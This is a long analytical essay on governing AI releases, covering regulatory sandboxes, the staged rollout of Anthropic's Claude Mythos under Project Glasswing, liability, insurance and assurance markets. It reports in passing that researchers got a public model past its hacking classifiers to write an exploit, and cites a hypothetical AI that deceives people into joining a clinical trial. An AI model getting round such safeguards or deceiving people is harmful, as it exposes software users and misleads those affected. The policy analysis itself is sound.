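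A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product, with limited users, under conditions that a regulator sets. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) traces the practice to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in 2015, counts more than 50 regulators that have since adopted it, and also describes American and German programmes for autonomous vehicles as sandboxes. In the British version, a firm with, say, a new way to send money abroad agrees a test plan with the regulator, tries the product on a small number of real customers for a few months, and must have a plan to protect them if it fails. The Authority reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in its first group were moving towards a wider launch. That may mean that it chose good firms, or that testing rarely stops a product. The high rate is weak evidence of safety, because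 one of the sandbox's purposes was to help new products reach the market.

### Learning by release, from GPT-2 onwards

AI developers often defend early release as the only way to learn. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the risks are real but believes that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Users do things that no tester anticipated, and a series of modest releases gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust. This is a good argument for releasing a system to some users, but it does not distinguish a staged rollout from a full launch with later updates, because learning protects people only if a bad result can stop the next release.

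OpenAI had tried a more cautious version in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories. In February it published the smallest of four versions and withheld the largest, citing the risk of fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated text from the largest version as only slightly more credible than text from the second-largest, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students at Brown University had already built and published their own copy of the largest model in August, so OpenAI no longer controlled whether a model of that size was available. OpenAI learned something from the delay, though it had not named a result that would have made it stop the release.

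### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners that would get access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar models, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

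Guerreiro and colleagues see Glasswing as a beta test, a limited release that produces information about risks before a wider one. Unlike a drug trial, which measures a danger without changing it, Glasswing was also supposed to reduce the danger by giving defenders a head start.

A small first stage protects the public only if outsiders stay out, and Anthropic's restriction on Mythos failed to keep them out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they had not used it for hacking, and Anthropic was investigating whether they had got in through a supplier's systems. Nobody reported any damage.

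In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 suspected flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were that severe. Repairs were much slower than discovery. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had a patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

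The most useful lesson from the first stage of Anthropic's Glasswing project was probably that flaws were found faster than they were fixed, which tests of the model alone would not have shown. This made the head start less useful than it looked, because users remain exposed until a flaw is fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, and 629 of them, about one in eight, had patches. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 marked as fixed in the dashboard's public ledger. Garrity argued that the work of sorting real flaws from false ones was shifting onto the maintainers the project had promised to help.

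Maintainers' experiences varied widely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault. The programmer who runs radare2, a tool for analysing software, asked for a scan, received 372 reports and could find no false positives among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). But radare2 is one person's hobby project, and its rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours.

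The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders could not check the results. He found the low number of patches odd and called it a big problem that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic withholds details because they would help attackers until users had installed the patches. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so people can later confirm that it has not changed the record. This is a reasonable answer about individual flaws, but it doesn't let outsiders judge, at the next gate, how well the last stage went.

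The next stages followed quickly, with about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joining on 2 June. Many of these organisations work in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

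On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Its main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that spot risky requests on subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. The partners' months of work had therefore provided little evidence about the classifiers, on which the safety of the public release depended. Anthropic had tested those separately and reported that over 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

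Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had persuaded Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker public models could do the same things, and that a new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

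Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the latest version for security work is still open only to organisations the company has vetted.

### Bystanders who never agreed

Critics say that if staged rollout is an experiment, it breaks the most basic rule of experiments on people, which is that they must consent. Volunteers in a drug trial sign a form that explains the risks and can leave when they like, but a pedestrian near a car being tested has neither protection. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

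Supporters can point out that nobody consents individually to ordinary traffic either. Learner drivers practise on public roads, and other road users accept it because a legislature made the rules and an instructor sits beside the learner. This reply works only where a public body has made the decision, and it leaves open which public should decide. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission opened San Francisco to robotaxis over the objections of city officials, including the fire chief.

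Medicine offers a better model than the learner driver. Since 1996, American rules have allowed trials of emergency treatment on patients who cannot consent, such as those whose hearts have stopped, under strict conditions. Researchers must consult the community where the trial will take place, publish their plans beforehand and their results afterwards, and appoint an independent committee to monitor the data. The treatment must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit.

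A robotaxi company could meet most of these conditions. The last is the hardest, because pedestrians gain only if the cars are safer than the human drivers they replace, which the trial is meant to find out. It seems fair to require the company to use attentive safety drivers and low speeds in an early stage, so that it adds almost nothing to a bystander's risk, and to pay for any harm without the victim having to prove fault. The objection is then a reason to require more assurance before the first stage, but not a reason to skip the stages, since a full launch would expose far more people who never agreed to it.

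For general-purpose models, bystanders are harder to identify. Glasswing's partners chose to take part, but their customers and the people whose data was stored in unpatched software did not. The restriction still left them better off than an immediate public release without safeguards would have.

### Developers who judge their own gates

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to conclude that it passed its safety tests. Guerreiro and colleagues reflect this concern in their economic model by assuming that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and do not bear all of the harm. In the remedy they derive, a regulator decides both whether to start with a limited test and whether to release the product afterwards.

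Glasswing shows why outsiders might worry. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. The two statements may be consistent, since the company had been improving the safeguards for months. But the April plan had set no measurable standard, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its requirements. Fortune (2026) reported a product manager at the company as saying it had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". Anthropic also chose who got early access, and organisations spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

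In Anthropic's defence, it kept a valuable product off the general market for two months when no law required it to. It also let the American and British governments and private firms attack the safeguards before launch. These testers could advise, but Anthropic decided whether to launch.

When the government intervened in June, the decision was no longer the company's, but the process went badly in a different way. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the concern. It argued that one narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody had settled beforehand what kind of bypass should trigger a halt, and a stage gate needs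 that criterion.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The company has also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, and says it wants binding rules for all developers. For now the arrangement is improvised. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". A scale written by the companies themselves would improve on that, but a regulator would still have to decide what score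 stops a release.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because users reached it through services the company could shut off. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards with further training and keep using the result, so the developer cannot return to an earlier stage of the rollout. This undermines the main argument for releasing early to learn, which Guerreiro and colleagues limit to cases where deployment is reversible.

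A developer can still stage the rollout before publishing a model's weights. It could first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and let outside teams try to strip the safeguards from a copy under supervision. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-2 served a similar purpose, though none of them could be recalled once released. Because published weights cannot be recalled, the final check before publication has to be much more rigorous than the earlier ones, and for a model with dangerous capabilities it comes close to requiring safety assurance before release.

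Competitors limit what a staged rollout can achieve, even when a developer keeps its own model's weights secure. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If so, Anthropic's staged rollout could give defenders several months to patch flaws, but it could not prevent attackers from getting the capability. The benefit depends on how many flaws they patch in that time.

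## The case for releasing first and correcting afterwards

A staged rollout protects people only if somebody has the power to refuse the next stage. Supporters of releasing first and correcting afterwards think nobody should have that power over most products. They would let companies sell new AI-enabled systems without asking permission, and would use lawsuits, recalls and better defences in the rest of society to deal with harm as it appeared.

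Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this default "permissionless innovation". Thierer's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which a new technology is presumed harmful until its makers prove it safe. Under Thierer's default, a robotaxi company would need no special permit for its first ride. If a car injured someone, the company would pay damages. If every car had the same fault, a regulator could order a recall, which can be quick when the fault is in software. In 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains, having already fixed the fault with a software update.

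Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) makes an exception to this default when the potential harm is severe enough, accepting strict advance controls on autonomous weapons and perhaps on some police profiling. The exception covers harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb". Because of that "or", a literal reading would include robotaxis and hospital triage tools. Thierer clearly doesn't intend this, since the essay puts the vast majority of AI products outside the exception, but it never explains how to decide which products qualify.

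### What regulators can know in advance

Thierer's main argument is that people know too little about a product before it is in use to write good rules for it. Such rules may forbid harmless things and miss harms that nobody expected. Companies find faults by trial and error, so a rule that stops the trials also stops people from learning how to make the product safer. Rules also go out of date. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated, though some of them may not have needed it.

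In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case in which testing before release failed. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what the doctors already knew.

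This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can mislead, but not that the tool had to be widely used before anyone could find out. Outside researchers discovered its poor performance by comparing its predictions with past records at one hospital system, and someone could have done that before hundreds of hospitals bought it.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, law professor Daniel Lyons (2026) applies the argument about knowledge to general-purpose models. Lyons distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't know what might happen. Like Carpenter and Ezell, Lyons thinks drugs involve mostly risk and language models mostly uncertainty. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot eliminate hallucinations, so Lyons doubts that a government office could certify a model as safe.

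But Lyons also expects companies to police themselves because they have "superior knowledge of their own models", with lawsuits reinforcing the incentive. The two points are compatible if developers know more than regulators but still don't know enough. In that case, uncertainty weakens liability as well as approval, because the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company take precautions against a harm it has not imagined. The argument from knowledge therefore favours liability over approval only for risks that the company can foresee and the regulator can't.

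### Harms that depend on context

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument, from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), doesn't depend on how much anyone knows. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input. A developer could prevent all such misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse.

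They therefore want most defences to be where an attack would do its damage. That means email filters and lists of dangerous websites for phishing, and controls on materials and laboratory orders for biological weapons. They still think testing models is useful, mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and they allow a few exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

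The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. This seems right. A developer can't tell from one email whether its author is a criminal, but it can find out whether its model gives anyone who asks useful help with a nerve agent.

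Dobbe starts from the same premise and reaches a much stricter conclusion, so the premise doesn't favour late checks over early ones. For example, a hospital can assess a tool in its own setting before using it with patients.

If the harm from a model's output depends on context, lawsuits against the developer are also harder. When a model wrote an innocent-looking email and a criminal added the malicious link, it is unclear what the developer did wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this. They think developers should bear some of the social cost of misuse, since they profit from good uses, but write that "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that".

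### Approval as protection for incumbents

Lyons's other objection, which would apply even if regulators knew everything, is that companies must pay for approval before a product has earned any money. If approval cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay it, but a start-up that had raised $15 million could not launch. The large company would then face fewer rivals, and those that remained would have to design their products around the same requirements. Lyons notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman was sincere about safety, but observes that established firms often welcome regulation because it reduces competition.

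Concentration can also be a safety problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products depend on one company's model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Legislators could exempt small companies or pay for their tests. But a small company can build a dangerous product, and Shavell's work on liability shows that the threat of a lawsuit may do little to deter the company. The objection is much stronger against requiring approval for every chatbot than against requiring it for a few systems with known dangerous capabilities. Since Lyons wrote, the Trump administration has moved the other way, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes its new arrangements as a de facto licensing system for AI models.

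### Resilience

Thierer's remedies are mostly legal. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability is better suited to AI than advance approval is, but they worry that victims will struggle to prove causation and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. They put more weight on resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. Measures that support resilience include reporting rules for accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and funds to help software maintainers repair flaws.

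They want regulation of AI in consequential uses, not permissionless innovation, and they credit the threat of losing a licence with restraining robotaxi companies. Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because California suspended its permits, which the state could do only because it already required them.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience from the history of computer security. Automated tools have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, on systems they knew better than attackers did, and security improved without a ban on the tools. The transition was rough, and for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that openly available models trail the best restricted ones by a few months at most,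 so restrictions leave little time for repairs.

The case therefore depends heavily on how fast repairs happen, and the slow patching in Anthropic's Glasswing project is discouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas the executive branch can issue an order to a few AI companies on its own. Resilience also shifts the cost of an AI product onto schools, hospitals and others who did not build it.

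*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI that could transform society, assumes that governments need years to build the necessary capacity and so have to start before dangerous capabilities arrive. Patching hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA also have to start before then. Resilience measures like these limit harm after a release, but most of the work has to happen beforehand.

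### When liability can replace approval

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) analyses when the threat of paying damages is enough to make a company careful. A company spends *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more, and an accident does harm *h*. Society is best off when the total of precautions and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, is smallest. Under strict liability, the company must pay for all the harm it causes, so this total is also its own expected cost. It will therefore choose the best level of precaution without a regulator telling it what to do.

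Most accident law uses negligence instead, under which a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. This also gives the company a reason to be careful, but no reason to limit how much it does. A robotaxi company that met the standard would pay nothing for its remaining accidents, so it would run more rides than if it had to pay for every accident. Shavell notes that the same problem affects any decision that courts find hard to include in the standard, such as what research to do. For an AI developer, such decisions could include whether to train a riskier model.

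The conclusion that liability is enough depends on conditions that often don't hold. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

The case for liability is stronger when the company understands the risk better than the state does. Waymo's engineers know more than an inspector about how their sensors behave in fog. But a government laboratory with classified knowledge of weapons may be better able than a developer to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make one.

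Whether the company can pay also matters, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Victims may also never sue. When a car hits a pedestrian, the victim usually knows who owns the car. But if a patient dies after a triage tool underrates the urgency of their case, the family may never learn that software was involved, and someone who loses money to a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport, where people can usually trace harm to a product, and social media, where researchers still dispute what the harm is. Courts can partly compensate by raising damages. If only one victim in four wins a claim, making the company pay four times the harm restores its incentive to prevent harm, provided it has the money.

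Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must also check careful companies. But Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents and that regulation should directly constrain major hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally best. A regulator can set a minimum that even a company with nothing to lose from a lawsuit must meet, and liability gives companies that know they are riskier than average a reason to do more.

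Courts can also demand more than an industry's normal practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo, so the court found the owner at fault. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight, because a court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

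### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a start-up has $100 million in assets, and its product has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But if the accident happens, the company goes bankrupt after paying $100 million, so its expected liability is $1 million. In Shavell's model, the company therefore weighs the cost of precautions against the probability of an accident multiplied by its assets, rather than by the harm.

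Suppose better monitoring would cost $5 million and halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the company expects a profit of $3 million from the product before damages, it will launch, although society can expect to lose $97 million overall.

Higher damages would not make the company more careful, because it already stands to lose everything. It would not be more careful if the possible harm were $100 billion either, because its expected liability would still be $1 million. The start-up that an approval requirement would keep out of the market is therefore also the one that lawsuits deter least.

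The example leaves out some incentives. Founders care about their reputations and may fear prison, and a company that expects to grow has more to lose than its current assets. The largest AI developers are also far richer than the company in the example. But American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would do about $13 trillion of harm, more than any company could pay.

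### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to make the start-up buy insurance for the full $10 billion. If insurers charged exactly the expected cost, the premium would be $100 million. The company would then launch only if it expected the product to earn more than that, and it would be willing to spend $5 million on monitoring that cut the premium by $50 million.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the monitoring is good. The worry that insurance makes people careless led to early resistance to the sale of liability cover, as Shavell recalls in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. Shavell argues that full insurance preserves the incentive to be careful when premiums depend on the precautions an insurer observes, and weakens it when they don't. An insurer asked to cover $10 billion would therefore want to examine the product before it went on sale.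 Compulsory insurance would bring back assurance before deployment, but a private company, not a regulator, would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

Insurers have been reluctant to take on that job. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake. Some insurers sell cover for AI failures, as Munich Re has since 2018,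 but the market offers nothing close to $10 billion for one start-up.

If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would amount to a ban. Supporters of the requirement might accept this as a sign that the product is too risky, but insurers also refuse risks because they have no past losses from which to calculate a price.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this problem for nuclear power by capping liability. American operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and they owe nothing beyond the total. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm an accident can do. Above the cap, an operator has no more financial reason to be careful than the start-up does above $100 million, so nuclear plants also need licences.

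### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into joining and some fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them, but the same fault in a more powerful system might have killed far more people than the company could compensate. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for that larger risk.

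Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. It expects to pay $10 million for the catastrophe, which is $90 million less than the expected harm. Suppose also that the fault has a 1 in 5 chance of first showing up in a small incident, after which the company repairs it. An extra $450 million in damages for the small incident would close the gap, since a fifth of $450 million is $90 million. The company would then have a reason to remove the fault before either event.

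A start-up with $100 million could not pay the extra damages, which is one reason Weil also supports compulsory insurance. Some American states don't allow insurance against punitive damages, so they would have to change their laws. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that, under the Constitution, punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the small incident did $1 million of damage, Weil's approach would require punitive damages of 450 times that amount.

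The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $45 million, not $450 million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are personal judgements that often differ by more than a factor of ten. Weil's proposal can't help with a catastrophe that comes without warning. It would probably work best for faults that often appear in minor incidents, because those incidents would give courts some evidence of how the faults develop.

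### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to make it easier to sue over software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a triage tool can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the tool was defective and caused the injury.

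The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely. Manufacturers are also liable for faults in later updates, and for failing to supply security updates, while the product remains under their control. These rules address Shavell's concern that companies may avoid being sued.

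They do much less about the other conditions. The directive does not require insurance, so the start-up still has only $100 million to lose. Victims also cannot use it to recover purely financial losses, or to sue over free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring claims based on a company's fault, but according to Kierans and colleagues, the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

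In most cases, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Thierer and Lyons argue for correcting harm afterwards because so many AI failures are impossible to foresee, but victims of those failures may get no compensation where the defence applies.

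## Whether assurance is a public good or a service to be sold

The threat of damages gives a company a reason to look for defects, but somebody still has to design the tests, run them and judge the results. The sceptic thinks engineers can sell this work like any other service once legislators have set the threshold. The opposing view is that a market will supply too little assurance because so many people benefit from it without paying. Each view is right about some parts of assurance.

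### How the parts of assurance differ

In economists' terms, a public good is neither rivalrous nor excludable, and a club good is only excludable. An apple is both, since eating it leaves less for others and its owner can refuse to share it, and that makes it a private good. (Fish in the open sea are rivalrous but not excludable, and economists call them a common good.)

Suppose an engineer works out a reliable way to measure how often robotaxis overlook pedestrians at night. A thousand companies can use the method as easily as one. It becomes a public good if the engineer publishes it, but it is a club good if the engineer's employer keeps it secret and charges for its use.

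The questions in a test for language models are slightly different because they can be used up. Once a developer has seen them, it can train its model on them, and the score then means little. This is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors keep some of their methods private.

A record of crashes and near misses remains just as useful after a second company reads it. But the company that collected the record can keep it private, and often has reason to, because publishing it would bring bad press and let rivals learn from its mistakes. Standards can also serve any number of readers, but ISO charges for most of the standards it publishes.

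Expert time is the clearest private good in the list, because an expert who is testing one company's model cannot test another's at the same time. Such experts are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models at the end of 2025.

Whether a company can limit the safety of a running system to paying customers depends on whom that safety protects. A robotaxi company can deny the benefit of its seatbelts to people who do not pay by refusing to carry them, but it cannot make its cars stop only for pedestrians who have paid.

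| Part of assurance | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut people out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | No | Only until publication | Club while secret, public afterwards |
| Test questions for AI models | Partly, since exposure spoils them | Yes | Closest to a club good |
| Incident data | No | Yes | Club, or public if the company has to publish |
| Standards | No | Yes, by charging | Club if sold, public if free |
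| Expert evaluators' time | Yes | Yes | Private |
| The finding behind a certificate | No | Yes, by keeping it confidential | Club if confidential, public if published |
| Safety of the running system, for users | No | Yes | Club |
| Safety of the running system, for bystanders | No | No | Public |

In most rows, the type of good depends on a decision. An incident log is a club good if its holders restrict access and a public good if they publish it, and a government can change its type by law. Only the evaluators' time and the bystanders' safety remain the same type of good regardless of such decisions.

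People's trust in certificates is close to a common good, although nothing in the table is one. Every auditor relies on that trust, and none can reserve a share of it. An auditor who sells lenient certificates therefore uses up trust that careful auditors also need.

### Free-riding and the Oxford Martin analysis

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) finds that the computing power, money and specialists needed for safety research are private goods, while the knowledge it produces is largely public. Blomquist and colleagues interpret IDAIS's Venice statement to mean that safety protocols and verification methods are the public good. They expect a market to fail mainly because of free-riding.

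Suppose a better test for dangerous behaviour would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million in accident costs. Together they would save $20 million, so the test is worth developing. But a company that developed it alone would lose $6 million, while the other four would each save $4 million without paying anything. Each company does best by waiting for another to pay, so they may never develop the test.

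If one company were large enough to save $12 million, it would develop the test out of self-interest, and the others would benefit too. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do the same for AI safety by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They warn that great powers acting alone might also speed up the race between them.

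The best use of public money depends on how contributions combine. One laboratory's breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended could serve everyone, so it makes sense to concentrate funding for that research on the best teams. Money for monitoring does the most good where monitoring is weakest, because a dangerous model built in the least careful country threatens all the others. Common standards need many countries to take part, because developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest.

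A second problem is that safety research often makes AI more capable. Research into how a model reaches its answers, for example, may help people both oversee the model and build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". This overlap gives governments a reason not to share safety research with rivals, and it lets companies present ordinary product development as safety work.

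Some safety work is separable from work on capability, including testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, procedures for handling incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. Reliability improvements and much alignment research, which aims to make a model pursue what its developers intend, are harder to separate.

The overlap also reduces free-riding on some of this work. Customers pay for reliability, so a company will fund research that makes its model more reliable, but it has much less reason to fund a testing protocol that its rivals will use too. Companies are therefore least likely to pay for the work that is safest to share, which makes that work the best candidate for public money.

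Blomquist and colleagues also worry that treating AI safety as a public good could weaken responsibility for it. People now tend to hold the leading developers and a few states responsible, and each of them may find it easier to leave the job to others if everyone shares it. Companies might also invest less in safety research if everyone expected them to give the results away. Blomquist and colleagues see advantages in starting with national and regional rules, as aviation and nuclear safety did, partly because this keeps it clear who has to do what.

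Calling AI safety assurance a public good does not mean the public has to pay for it. Clean air is a public good, and a factory that pollutes it still has to fit a filter. The case for charging whoever creates the risk from AI is similarly strong, though it is reasonable to fear that politicians and companies might use the phrase "public good" to argue otherwise.

Countries that mostly import AI have a different complaint, which is that safety requirements written in richer countries might slow their access to a technology they need for development. Poorer countries raised a similar objection in climate negotiations, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN's climate convention.

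### What a market in assurance can do

A market in certificates can form without any government, because suppliers of good products need a way to prove that they are good.

Suppose ten suppliers each offer hospitals a triage tool. Five of the tools are good and worth £200,000 to a hospital, and five are poor and worth £40,000. A good tool costs £150,000 to supply. If hospitals cannot tell the tools apart, they will pay no more than the average value, £120,000. That does not cover the cost of a good tool, so the suppliers of good tools drop out and only the poor tools remain.

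Now suppose a respected assessor offers to examine any tool for £20,000. A good supplier can pay the fee, charge up to £200,000 and make a profit of up to £30,000. A poor supplier would fail, so it does not apply. Hospitals get better tools, and the suppliers pay for the assessor out of the higher price.

Steady demand would also let assessors specialise. Brundage and colleagues note that SecureBio already concentrates on biological risks and Apollo Research on deception by models. They argue that a larger set of private auditors would develop better methods, and that governments would not need all the expertise themselves. Developers cannot safely publish much of what outsiders would like to know about a frontier model, because it is a trade secret or would help an attacker, but an auditor can read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion.

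A paid assessor may also help a team improve its system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of assurance from an audit, which they describe as a check on results, usually after deployment and often to assign blame. Their assessor starts earlier, interviews people from managers to affected communities, and scores each stage of the work against good practice. They tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They also asked six experts to review the method. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to a safer system, which would take long studies of many systems.

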